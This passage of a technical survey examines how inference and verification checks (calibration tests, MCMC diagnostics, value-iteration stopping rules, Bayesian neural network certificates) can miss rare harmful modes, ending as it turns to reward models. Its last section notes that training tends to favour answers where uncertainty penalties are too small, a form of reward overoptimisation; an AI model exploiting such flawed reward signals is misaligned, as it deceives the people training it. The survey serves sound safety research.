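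Uniform ranks mean that the algorithm is calibrated on average over data sets simulated from the prior, so an algorithm that fails only on unusual data could still pass. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 ranks into 20 bins, and the algorithm is badly wrong on 1% of data sets. Even if all ten bad ranks land in one bin, its count only rises from 50 to about 60, and chance alone moves it by about 7. This is a serious gap for safety work because data from a dangerous system may well be unusual under a prior under which most systems are safe.

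Yao and colleagues adapted the test to VI by replacing the rank with the probability that the fit assigns to values below the true one. Most variational fits would fail a test of uniformity because their spread is wrong, so the adapted test only checks whether the histogram is symmetric around 0.5. If fits tend to be too high, the true value usually lies in their lower half, and the histogram has more small probabilities than large ones. A symmetric histogram suggests that the centre of the fit is right on average. In the linear regression with 100 predictors, they simulated 1,000 data sets and plotted the results for two of the coefficients. Both histograms were symmetric but U-shaped, so the best guesses were unbiased but the intervals were too narrow.

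A test that averages over simulated data sets can miss a large error. In the cancer classifier, VI missed a mode and so greatly underestimated one feature's effect, yet the feature's coefficient passed the test. The coefficient's prior is symmetric around zero, so over many simulated data sets the underestimates of positive effects cancel the underestimates of negative ones. The histogram for a related scale parameter was lopsided, so checking that parameter too would reveal the missing mode.

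A tester who has real cases with known parameter values can also use ranks to detect model error. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) used 1,000 such held-out cases, with 500 posterior draws for each, to test methods on problems where the simulator was wrong. On one problem, methods that had also learned from calibration data produced nearly uniform ranks, while those trained only on simulations did not.

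### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

Many scientific models exist only as simulators. A program can generate data for any parameter values, but nobody can compute the likelihood. Researchers often train a neural network to output a posterior, using simulated pairs of parameters and data. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested neural networks and older simulation-based methods on seven problems, from a queueing model to collisions between black holes.

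One study measured *coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside the region to which an algorithm assigns a given probability. A 95% region should contain the true value in at least 95% of simulated cases. The methods learned from between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, especially when it had few simulations, and a large number of simulations did not guarantee good coverage.

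They argue for measuring coverage because the usual measures of accuracy treat overconfidence and excess caution alike. In their example, a classifier can distinguish an overconfident approximation from the true posterior as easily as it can an overly cautious one. But the overconfident approximation excludes plausible parameter values, so a scientist who relies on it may reject a correct theory, while the cautious one only fails to exclude some wrong values.

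The results were worst for methods that build a posterior for one data set at a time, over several rounds of simulation. One possible reason is that later rounds run few simulations in any region that an early round wrongly ruled out, so the error is never corrected. These methods are also the hardest to test. Measuring their coverage meant repeating the whole procedure for 300 data sets, which took about 2,800 CPU-days for the average method, compared with 200 for networks that handle any data set after a single training run. With those networks, people can also test the same network they will use, and partly correct it by reporting the region with a measured coverage of 95% instead of the nominal 95% region.

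Averaging the posteriors of five independently trained networks consistently raised coverage, though not always to the nominal level. The Liège group behind the study then looked for methods that are cautious by design. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes two. The first, called balancing, adds a term to the training objective that favours calibrated or underconfident posteriors. The second uses a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many plausible settings of its weights and starts from a prior designed to be calibrated before any training. With only about ten simulations, its posteriors were cautious or at most slightly overconfident, but it can need orders of magnitude more simulations than an ordinary network to produce equally informative posteriors. The thesis offers no guarantee against overconfidence, and the Bayesian network itself uses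 mean-field VI to approximate the posterior over its weights.

When simulations take a lot of computing time, fewer are available for training and testing, so the test gets weaker along with the method. In a cosmology problem where 44,100 simulations had taken over 35 million CPU-hours, Delaunoy used 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. With 200 test cases, the standard error of a 95% coverage estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, and a correct 99% region would miss the true value only about twice. That is too few cases to check a claimed error rate of one in a thousand.

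### Comparing a chain with the target density

MCMC users can compute the prior times the likelihood at any point, but R-hat does not use this product. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Roy, 2019) describes a tool that Roy and Anand Dixit built to use it. If a chain has covered the whole posterior, dividing the prior times the likelihood by the chain's own density gives the normalising constant $Z$ at every point. If the chain is stuck in a region with posterior probability $w$, its density there is too high by a factor of $1/w$, so the division gives $wZ$ instead. The tool estimates this value from the chain, calculates $Z$ separately by numerical integration, and reports the relative difference, which is roughly the share of the posterior that the chain has missed.

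In the company's defect test, suppose a chain never leaves the two states with a broken monitor, and spends 90% of its time in the one with a sound model and 10% in the one with a defective model. The prior times the likelihood is 0.090 in the first state and 0.010 in the second. Dividing these by the fractions of time spent there gives 0.1 in both cases. The correct constant is 0.2, so the tool reports 0.5, which means half of the posterior is missing.

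Roy applied the tool to a target with six modes, starting four chains in the same mode and running each for 30,000 steps. R-hat fell below his limit of 1.1 within 3,000 steps, and the chains also passed two older tests that compare parts of a single chain. The tool's output was 0.88, far above the 0.05 that Dixit and Roy allow, so the chains had missed about 88% of the target.

A low value means that the chain has covered most of the posterior. The chain could still have missed a dangerous mode with 1% of the probability, since that would raise the value only to 0.01. The larger problem is that the numerical integration is feasible only with a few unknowns, and users who can do it could probably compute the posterior without MCMC.

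### Stein discrepancies

Stein discrepancies avoid the integration because they use only the slope of the log density, which does not depend on $Z$. Roy calls a version by Jackson Gorham and Lester Mackey promising for this reason. For a single unknown with posterior density $p$ and any smooth function $g$ that does not grow too fast,

$$E_p\big[g'(x) + g(x)\,(\log p)'(x)\big] = 0,$$

because the expression inside the brackets, multiplied by $p$, is the derivative of $g(x)\,p(x)$, which is zero at both extremes. The test takes a set of draws from any algorithm, computes the average in brackets, and reports the largest value over a whole class of functions $g$. The *kernel* Stein discrepancy uses a class for which this maximum has a simple formula.

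For a standard normal target and $g(x)=x$, the expression in brackets is $1-x^2$. It averages to zero over draws with the correct standard deviation of 1, but to 0.36 over draws with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the test detects this kind of overconfidence without exact draws for comparison.

The discrepancy is very insensitive to the relative weight of separated modes. Take an equal mixture of two bell curves with centres 16 standard deviations apart, as in Smola's example, and suppose that all the draws come from one of them. Near that mode, the slope of the log density is almost exactly what it would be without the other mode. The weights affect the slope only in the region between the modes, where there are practically no draws. For any function $g$ with values between −1 and 1, the expected average is at most about $2\times10^{-14}$, while the sampling noise from a million draws is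 around $10^{-3}$. Draws split 50:50, 99:1 or 100:0 would all pass. A small discrepancy is therefore evidence that the draws have the right shape in the places the sampler visited, but it provides almost no information about how much probability lies elsewhere.

Wang, Kasprzak and Huggins (2023) point out in *A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations* that the number is also hard to interpret. A discrepancy of 0.36 does not translate into an error in any quantity the user cares about. They add that the discrepancy's guarantees require a condition on how the density behaves far from the centre, and that this condition is not always easy to verify.

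### Short chains that start from the approximation

Wang and colleagues' diagnostic gives a lower bound on the error in a particular summary, such as one variable's mean or variance. The user draws a few hundred starting points from the approximation, runs a short MCMC chain from each, and compares the summary at the start with the summary at the end. The chains don't need to converge, only to move towards the posterior without overshooting, because the change in the summary is then part of the original error. The bound is the smallest absolute value in the confidence interval for that change, which is zero if the interval includes zero.

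The mean-field fit at a correlation of 0.95 gives each variable a variance of 0.0975 instead of 1. Suppose the chains start from this fit and redraw each variable in turn given the other. After two rounds, the variance of the second variable has risen to 0.40. Ignoring sampling noise, the fit's variance must therefore be at least 0.30 too small. The actual error is 0.90, so two rounds are enough to show that the fit is inaccurate but not enough to correct it.

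A bound near zero is less informative, because either the approximation is good or the chains have hardly moved. Wang and colleagues therefore check the correlation between each chain's starting and final positions, which should be close to zero if the chains mix well. In the example it is 0.40. The test can still reliably show that the fit is bad, but showing that it is good would require longer chains or a better sampler.

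The tests used 386 chains, enough to estimate a mean to within a tenth of a standard deviation. On correlated Gaussians, the diagnostic correctly showed that VI's means were accurate and its variances were not, whereas $\hat k$ rejected the whole fit in almost every case. On three models of real data, the diagnostic added between 2% and 28% to VI's computation.

These chains start where the approximation places its probability, so they are unlikely to find a mode that it missed, and the correlation check can still pass. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating VI from varied starting points as a precaution. The check can also miss errors in the tails. In the example, even if all 386 chains had reached the exact posterior, there would be a 59% chance that none ended above 3, where the fit is badly wrong.

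### Coupled chains

Coupling gives an upper bound on the error, which is more useful for safety if it is tight. It runs two copies of the same chain, with random numbers shared so that each copy follows the sampler's rule and the two stay together once they meet. One copy is $K$ steps ahead of the other, and $\tau$ is the number of steps the leading copy has taken when they meet.

If most pairs have met by a given time, the distribution of the chain at that time must be close to its distribution $K$ steps later, because the two copies are usually in the same place. The probabilities of any event at the two times can differ by no more than the chance that a pair has not yet met. Adding up these differences over $K$ steps, another $K$ steps and so on leads all the way to the long-run distribution. For any event $A$,

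$$|P_t(A) - p(A)| \le \sum_{j\ge1} \Pr(\tau > t + jK),$$

where $P_t$ is the chain's distribution after $t$ steps and $p$ is the posterior. The user can estimate the right-hand side by running many pairs and recording when they meet. No exact draws are necessary.

The inequality always holds, but the estimate of its right-hand side can be badly wrong. Suppose again that 1% of starting points lead to a dangerous mode and that chains cannot cross between modes in any feasible run. About 2% of pairs then start in different modes, so there is a 14% chance that none of 100 pairs do. If none do, all the pairs meet quickly and the estimated error falls to zero. In the other 86% of cases, at least one pair never meets, which is easy to notice. Four chains checked with R-hat miss the mode 96% of the time, so this is a great improvement, but part of it comes from using 200 chains.

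Precision is limited too. If 1,000 pairs out of 1,000 have met by some time, the chance of not having met could still be about 0.3%. That bound is too coarse to distinguish a harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one with a probability of 1 in a million.

### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

Bidirectional Monte Carlo bounds $\log p(y)$ from above and below, which gives an upper bound on the KL divergence that the ELBO alone does not determine. It works on simulated data because, as in simulation-based calibration, the parameter value that generated a data set is an exact draw from that data set's posterior.

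The simplest version needs only likelihoods. The average likelihood over draws from the prior equals $p(y)$, and because the logarithm is concave, the average *log*-likelihood over those draws is at most $\log p(y)$. The average of one divided by the likelihood over draws from the posterior equals $1/p(y)$, so by the same concavity the average log-likelihood over posterior draws is at least $\log p(y)$.

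In the company's defect test, the two averages are −2.31 and −0.96, and the exact value of −1.61 lies between them. The mean-field fit has an ELBO of −1.80, so someone without the exact table could conclude that the remaining KL divergence is at most 0.85, and its true value is 0.195.

The full method narrows the gap by moving from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions, taking MCMC steps at each one, and then running the same path backwards from the exact draw. The average gap between the two limits is also an upper bound on the KL divergence between the forward sampler's output and the posterior, so if the gap is small, both the estimate of $\log p(y)$ and the sampler are accurate.

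With real data, the user has no exact posterior draw to start the backward run and has to assume that the sampler performs about as well as it did on the simulations. The test can also miss rare modes. If the harmful mode has 1% of the posterior probability, only about one backward run in a hundred starts there, and the other 99 may show a small gap even though the forward sampler never reaches the mode.

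### The local learning coefficient

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, use MCMC to estimate the local learning coefficient, a measure of a trained network's complexity whose exact value is known in some cases. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, and the minimum is *degenerate* if the weights can change in some directions with almost no effect on the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

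For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the volume is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, which is zero along both axes, $\lambda=1/4$. An ordinary minimum with $d$ weights has $\lambda=d/2$, and degenerate minima have smaller values. In several studies, changes in $\lambda$ during training coincided with changes in a network's behaviour. Researchers have estimated $\lambda$ in language models with up to 100 million weights.

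The estimator samples weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$, from a density proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\big), \qquad \beta = 1/\log n,$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples and $\gamma$ keeps the sampler close to $w^*$. It then computes

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

If the pull towards $w^*$ is weak, a weight adds 1/2 to this when the loss rises quadratically with it, and 1/4 when the loss rises as its fourth power.

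For large networks, researchers usually sample with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step estimates the slope of $-\log$ density from a small batch of examples, moves the weights a little way down it, and adds random noise. Unlike the Metropolis algorithm, SGLD has no accept-or-reject step to correct its errors, so it can converge to the wrong distribution.

Even without the noise from using small batches, the step size $\varepsilon$ affects accuracy at a quadratic minimum. In a direction where $-\log$ density has curvature $h$, the long-run variance of the weights is too large by a factor of $1/(1-\varepsilon h/4)$, and the run diverges once $\varepsilon h$ reaches 4. After $T$ small steps from $w^*$, the variance has reached only a fraction $1-e^{-\varepsilon hT}$ of its limit. If $\varepsilon h=1$ in the steepest direction and another direction is 100,000 times flatter,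 then after 50,000 steps the steep direction adds 0.67 to the estimate and the flat one adds 0.20, when both should add 0.5. A smaller step would reduce the error in the steep direction and increase it in the flat one. At some step sizes such errors may cancel, and the total will then look right even though the individual contributions are wrong.

### A benchmark with exact answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested SGLD and four related samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. A single matrix could compute the same function, but with two or more layers the networks' minima are degenerate, and mathematicians have recently found formulas for their $\lambda$. The existing proofs that SGLD converges do not apply to these networks, because the proofs require the slope of the log density to grow no faster than linearly.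 Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of an $N$-layer network is a polynomial of degree $2N$.

The experiments used two kinds of minimum. "Special" points are the most degenerate, and the networks there had between about 100,000 and 100 million weights. "Generic" points are usually less degenerate, but calculating $\lambda$ for them is so laborious that these networks had at most about 10,000 weights. Each setting was run on 100 problems, with a single chain of 50,000 steps per problem, and the first 90% of the steps were discarded.

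All five samplers had an average error close to zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the runs at those step sizes broke down numerically. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which give each weight its own step size, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked networks by $\lambda$ more accurately, and this ranking is often what researchers need for interpretability work.

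SGLD was accurate at generic minima but underestimated $\lambda$ at special ones. Larger steps mostly produced more breakdowns. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD consistently overestimated $\lambda$ at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. On small networks, two samplers that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT, did best across both kinds of minimum. On larger networks, the adaptive samplers did better at special minima, but nobody knows which sampler is best at generic minima because the exact values there cannot be obtained.

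Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD partly because its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump orders of magnitude above $d/2$, the highest possible true value, and the loss shows large spikes. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in the loss.

They then estimated $\lambda$ for the attention heads of a small language model, where the true values are unknown. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over training at different step sizes and returned error values when the steps were too large. Plain SGLD was inconsistent, and they warn that it can give plausible but inaccurate results with no obvious sign of a problem. However, this test measures stability, which is not enough to show accuracy. In their own benchmark, RMSPropSGLD also had low variance at generic points, but its estimates there were consistently too high.

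### How far a pass on known cases transfers

If a method fails on a problem with a known answer, the method or its code cannot be trusted on similar problems. A pass shows that the method can work, but how far that result applies to a new problem depends on whether the two problems share the features that make inference difficult.

Hitchcock and Hoogland note that $\lambda$ in deep linear networks always equals half the local codimension, roughly the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit on $\lambda$, so other networks can be more degenerate than anything in the benchmark. Plain SGLD was already least accurate at the benchmark's most degenerate points, so its errors there are probably a poor guide to how large they could be in other networks. The way the step size was chosen is also hard to reuse in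 other networks. In the comparison of special and generic points, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size that gave the most accurate results, which requires knowing the right answers.

In the 1999 experiments, belief propagation gave good results on the small disease network but not on the real one, where the diseases were much rarer.

A test of a safety estimate should usually include a harm as rare as the one being estimated. A team can build a version of its model in which a harmful mode has a known probability, then lower that probability from 10% to 1%, 0.1% and below until the method stops finding the mode. If the method misses the mode at 0.1%, its failure to find harm in the real model is no evidence against a harm with a probability of 0.01%.

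## Probabilistic verification: stopping rules and certificates

A probabilistic model checker is a program that can calculate the probability that a system ever fails, given the system's possible states and the probability of each move between them. These programs commonly use value iteration. Unlike MCMC, value iteration has known stopping rules that guarantee a limit on the numerical error, but widely used model checkers have not always applied them by default.

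### Value iteration and its usual stopping rule

A *Markov chain* moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with a fixed probability, whatever happened earlier. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a controller or an adversary picks an action $a$ in each state, and the system then moves to $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$. The basic question is how likely it is that the system will ever reach a failure state. For an MDP, a safety analyst usually wants to know the highest such probability over all ways of choosing actions.

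Call this probability $v(s)$. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in any state from which failure is impossible. In every other state,

$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v(s').$$

Value iteration starts with 0 everywhere except in the failure states, and repeatedly recalculates the left side from the right. After $k$ sweeps, the value of a state is the highest probability of failing within $k$ steps. The values converge to the exact answer from below, so stopping early always understates the risk of failure. If the user asks for the probability of reaching a safe state instead, stopping early understates the probability of safety, which is a cautious error.

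The usual rule stops the run when no value has changed by more than a tolerance, often $10^{-6}$, in absolute or relative terms. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) write in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that the tolerance has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error. They add that the error is within the tolerance on most models people have studied, which may be why the problem went unnoticed for so long.

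The hardness results for Bayesian networks do not rule out a guarantee here, because a model checker of this kind lists every state explicitly. Linear programming solves an MDP exactly in time polynomial in the number of states. However, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023) note in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* that it performs poorly on large models. The difficulty is the number of states, which doubles with each two-valued component.

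### A system that fails or retires

Suppose that at each step a system fails with probability $10^{-7}$, retires safely with probability $10^{-7}$, and otherwise continues. One of the two eventually happens, and they are equally likely, so the true failure probability is 0.5. Value iteration has a single value to update:

$$v_k = 10^{-7} + (1-2\times10^{-7})\,v_{k-1}, \qquad v_0 = 0.$$

The first sweep changes the value from 0 to $10^{-7}$. This change is below the absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$, so the algorithm stops and returns a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ for a system that fails half the time.

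With a relative tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the run stops after about 912,000 sweeps and gives 0.083, which is closer but still only a sixth of the correct value. Throughout the run, the remaining error is five million times the next change. The changes are small only because the system takes a long time to fail or retire.

### Bounds from both sides

A user could notice this mistake by also calculating the probability of retirement. After one sweep it is $10^{-7}$ too, and the two probabilities add up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ instead of 1.

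*Interval iteration*, which Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege proposed, uses the same idea. It runs value iteration a second time with every undecided state starting at 1, so the values fall towards the answer from above. In the example, the upper value after $k$ sweeps is one minus the probability of having retired by then. The bounds are 0.083 and 0.917 when the relative rule stops. Interval iteration continues until the bounds differ by less than twice the tolerance, then returns their midpoint. This takes about 66 million sweeps, but the result is certain to be within $10^{-6}$ of 0.5.

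The upper values can get stuck when an MDP has a group of states among which the system can circle forever. A value of 1 in each state keeps the others at 1, so no sweep lowers them. The tool therefore has to merge each such group into one state first. This is harder in a stochastic game, where a second player works against the first, because the right states to merge depend on the values being computed. Křetínský and colleagues solve this by temporarily merging states according to the current bounds. Their paper gives the first guaranteed stopping rules for total and long-run average rewards in such games.

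*Sound value iteration* gets its bounds from a different calculation. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, keep track of two numbers for each state: the probability $x_k(s)$ of failing within $k$ steps, and the probability $y_k(s)$ of still being undecided after $k$ steps. In a Markov chain, let $h$ be the highest failure probability of any undecided state. A system starting from that state either fails within $k$ steps or is still undecided, and in the second case its chance of failing later is at most $h$. So $h \le x_k + y_k h$, which gives

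$$h \le \frac{x_k}{1-y_k}.$$

This ratio is the share of failures among the runs that have already ended. Its largest value over all undecided states is an upper bound on every state's failure probability, and its smallest value is a lower bound. The retirement example has only one undecided state, so both bounds equal $10^{-7}/(2\times10^{-7}) = 0.5$ after one sweep.

Quatmann and Katoen also ran the two leading model checkers, PRISM and Storm, on a five-state MDP where the true probability is 0.75. With plain value iteration and a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. Interval iteration gave a correct result but took about 300,000 iterations. On 130 benchmark problems, sound value iteration was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average, and its best variant was competitive with plain value iteration.

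### Guessing an upper bound and proving it

Checking an upper bound can be much easier than finding one, and Hartmanns and Kaminski's *optimistic value iteration* makes use of this. It runs plain value iteration until the usual stopping rule is met, raises every value slightly, and does one more sweep on the raised values. If the sweep doesn't increase any of them, the raised values are a proven upper bound.

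The proof uses the fact that raising the values on the right side of the update can never lower the result. Ordinary value iteration starts below the guess, so after one sweep its values are no higher than those produced by applying the same sweep to the guess, which are no higher than the guess. The same argument applies to every later sweep, so the limit cannot exceed the guess.

In the retirement example, the first guess is about 0.0833334. The next sweep raises this value, so the method rejects the guess, tightens the tolerance and continues. It rejects about twenty guesses before one passes.

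| Method | Sweeps | Result (true: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, absolute tolerance $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Plain, relative tolerance $10^{-6}$ | 912,000 | 0.083 |
| Interval iteration | 66 million | 0.5, to within $10^{-6}$ |
| Optimistic value iteration | about 70 million | 0.5, to within a relative $10^{-6}$ |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | 0.5 |

The example favors sound value iteration, which needs more sweeps when undecided states differ in their chances of failure. On 94 benchmark problems, Hartmanns and Kaminski found that the optimistic method usually took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration. Excluding model preparation time, it was generally faster than interval and sound value iteration. All three methods gave correct results wherever a reference answer was available. Plain value iteration sometimes gave wrong results, and not only on the model that researchers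 had built to expose the problem.

The optimistic method is not guaranteed to finish, though a run that doesn't end gives no false answer. A guess can be a valid upper bound and still fail the test, because some of its values rise in the next sweep while others fall. Hartmanns and Kaminski never saw this prevent a run from ending on a practical model.

### Rounding

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round floating-point numbers. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) checked whether a model's failure probability, which is $0.5+10^{-18}$, was at most 0.5. The correct answer is no, but Storm returned yes even with its option for sound methods, as did another model checker, mcsta, with interval iteration. PRISM's result with interval iteration depended on the tolerance.

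An error of $10^{-18}$ rarely matters, but rounding can also stop a run far from the answer. In a 2020 competition, mcsta ran value iteration until the values stopped changing altogether. On 9 of the 44 problems it attempted this way, the result still differed from the true value by more than the tolerance.

The retirement example shows how this can happen. In 32-bit arithmetic that rounds after each multiplication and addition, the value stops changing at 0.417 because each further increase is rounded away. More iterations would not bring it closer to the correct value of 0.5. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gets to within about a billionth of 0.5.

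Hartmanns fixes this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The interval then always contains the exact answer, but it may stop shrinking before it reaches the requested width. For the retirement example in 32-bit arithmetic, it would run from 0.25 to almost exactly 1. An interval that wide is nearly useless as an estimate, but the user can see that from its width.

On 31 benchmark problems, the slowdown from changing the rounding direction depended heavily on the processor and the code. The standard C function for changing it slowed the calculation drastically on Windows, while direct processor instructions roughly doubled the running time on a recent Intel laptop. Newer instructions that specify the rounding direction within each operation added almost no time.

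### Defaults in PRISM and Storm

According to Quatmann and Katoen, PRISM and Storm both used plain value iteration by default in 2018. In Hartmanns's 2021 tests, PRISM 4.7 still had an unsound default, and Storm 1.6.4 also returned a wrong result with its default settings. Both tools returned the right result with exact rational arithmetic, which is feasible only for relatively small models.

Defaults can change with any release, so a published failure probability is hard to judge without the tool's version, the method and the tolerance. The same would be true for a team that modelled a language-model agent as a Markov chain, but if the team estimated the transition probabilities from the agent's logs, it would also face model error. If the failure probability per step in the retirement example were $2\times10^{-7}$ instead of $10^{-7}$, the answer would be 67% instead of 50%, yet a log of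 a million steps would usually contain no failures at either rate.

### Certificates for Bayesian neural networks

Some researchers have tried to prove safety probabilities directly for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. Drawing weights $w$ from this distribution gives an ordinary network $f^w$. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, study the probability that a network drawn in this way is safe for a whole region of inputs:

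$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \Pr_{w\sim q}\big(f^w(x)\in S \text{ for every } x\in T\big).$$

Here $T$ might be the set of all slightly altered versions of an image, $S$ is the set of acceptable outputs, and $q$ is the distribution over weights learned in training, usually by variational inference. A network is unsafe if any input in $T$ produces an output outside $S$, however rare that input is.

The method finds a lower bound in four steps:

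1. Draw a weight vector from $q$ and build a box around it by giving each weight a range.
2. Push the ranges of the inputs and weights through the network layer by layer. The smallest and largest products of a weight and an input occur at the ends of their ranges, so simple arithmetic gives a range that is certain to contain each output.
3. If the output ranges lie inside $S$, every network in the box is safe, so keep the box. Otherwise discard it.
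4. Repeat, make sure that the boxes do not overlap, and add up their probabilities under $q$.

Suppose a network has two weights, $f(x) = w_1 + w_2x$, takes inputs from 0 to 1, and is safe if its output stays between −3 and 3. Every network with both weights between −1.5 and 1.5 is safe, so this box of weights is safe. If $q$ treats the weights as independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.0975, the box has a probability of 99.9997%, and the method can certify that at least this share of networks drawn from $q$ is safe.

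Discarding boxes can only lower the result, so the bound holds even if the boxes are chosen poorly, though it may then be too low to be useful.

### Reported results and scale

The 2020 paper tested a network with 512 hidden neurons that advises pilots whether to climb or descend to avoid a collision. For four properties, such as never advising a descent in a given region, the lower bounds were between 0.970 and 0.9999 and took between 26 seconds and just over two minutes to compute. A refinement that bounds each layer with sloping lines instead of constant ranges raised the lowest bound to 0.980 but took about five times as long.

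On handwritten digits, the method certified a safety probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. However, the tests on two-layer networks allowed each pixel to change by only 0.001.

In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) added upper bounds, which can show that a network is probably unsafe. They divided the input space of another collision-avoidance system, a set of 40 networks, into 1.8 million regions. They report that the safety probability was above 0.98 in 74% of the regions and below 0.05 in about 20%, with the rest undecided. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so many of its correct decisions were not robust. The calculation took 61 hours on parallel hardware.

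These percentages are hard to reconcile with the settings in the paper, which describes five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of the sampled weights. For one normally distributed weight, that range contains at most 98.8% of the probability. For 1,000 independent weights, the box contains at most $0.988^{1000}$, or a few millionths, and these networks have about 5,000 parameters, according to the paper. Five such boxes could not add up to 98%. The actual settings or the calculation must have differed from the description, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

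The same arithmetic makes the method difficult to scale. Even with 1,000 weights, a single box has to extend more than four standard deviations in every direction to contain 98% of the probability, and wide boxes produce output ranges too loose to prove anything. Using photographs of two kinds of traffic sign, Wicker and colleagues could not certify a network with 98% accuracy on any image they tried. For a network trained specifically for robustness, they certified decisions on 53.8% of 250 images, but its accuracy was only 72%.

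### Later methods

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) bounds the network's average output under $q$, which usually determines its final decision, without using weight boxes. The method works backwards from the last layer, averaging over each layer's weights and enclosing the result between piecewise-linear functions. This recursion resembles value iteration, but it needs no stopping rule because a network has a fixed number of layers. The paper reports improvements of up to four orders of magnitude in both tightness and speed over earlier methods.

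An average can hide rare bad outcomes, so *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the average over the worst cases, such as the worst 25%. The method samples both inputs and weights, so the bound holds with a stated confidence, not with certainty. It uses random inputs rather than the worst input in a region. The theorem's margin of error is inversely proportional to the share of cases averaged, so it is 100 times wider for the worst 1% than for all cases.

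They also estimate the region that contains nearly all of the network's outputs. For a network with ten outputs and a region with 20 faces, their formula requires about 55 million samples for 99% confidence that at most one output in a million falls outside the region.

### The fitted distribution and the exact posterior

The certificates bound probabilities under $q$. The central proposition in the 2020 paper assumes that the weights come from $q$, and its proof does not depend on how close $q$ is to the exact posterior. This is easy to miss in the 2023 paper, which uses the usual symbol for the posterior, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, for whatever distribution the inference method produced, and describes its bounds as sound for the whole posterior.

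The two-weight network shows how much this can matter. Its $q$ is the earlier mean-field fit to a posterior with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Under that exact posterior, about 13% of networks are unsafe. Every step of the certificate's proof is correct, but its upper bound on that fraction is three in a million, about 40,000 times too low.

The choice of approximation also affects robustness estimates. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) drew networks from three approximate posteriors, checked each network with a verifier, and estimated the share that were robust. On images of ones and sevens, the estimates from variational inference and from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC, varied smoothly with the size of the permitted change to the image. Estimates from the third approximation, dropout,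 dropped almost directly from 1 to 0. All three had similar accuracy on ordinary images. Each estimate was guaranteed, with 92.5% confidence, to be within 0.075 of the true share, but this guarantee covers only the error from drawing a limited number of networks, not the error from drawing them from the wrong distribution.

The problem remains with MCMC. Wicker and colleagues treat a finite set of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws as if it were the whole posterior, with each draw as a box of zero width. If the chain missed a mode that contains unsafe networks, the certificate also leaves out those networks.

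The distribution $q$ is the right one to use if the deployed system draws its weights from $q$ each time it makes a prediction. In that case, $P_{\text{safe}}$ describes that system, whether or not $q$ resembles the posterior. Wicker and colleagues mention related work that changes the distribution so that unsafe weights have zero probability. The certificate is misleading when someone reads it as the probability, given the data, that a learned model is safe. A guardrail that used the certificate to decide whether to allow an action would be treating it as that probability.

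A certificate for the approximate posterior also gives a guarantee for the exact posterior if the user has an upper bound on the KL divergence between them. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For the two-weight network, the divergence is 1.16, so the guaranteed share of safe networks falls from 99.9997% to about 24%. The true share is 87%, so this bound is valid but weak. Supporting a claim that at most one network in 10,000 is unsafe would require a divergence below about $2\times10^{-8}$.

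## Uncertainty estimates in reward models

Developers use a reward model to score a language model's answers, then train the language model to get higher scores. Some also use an approximate posterior to estimate how uncertain each score is, and penalise uncertain ones. Training then tends to favour answers for which the approximation is overconfident, because these are penalised too little. A safety certificate computed under the wrong distribution can also mislead people, but usually nobody is searching for the cases where it is most wrong, as the optimiser in effect does here.

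### Reward models and overoptimisation

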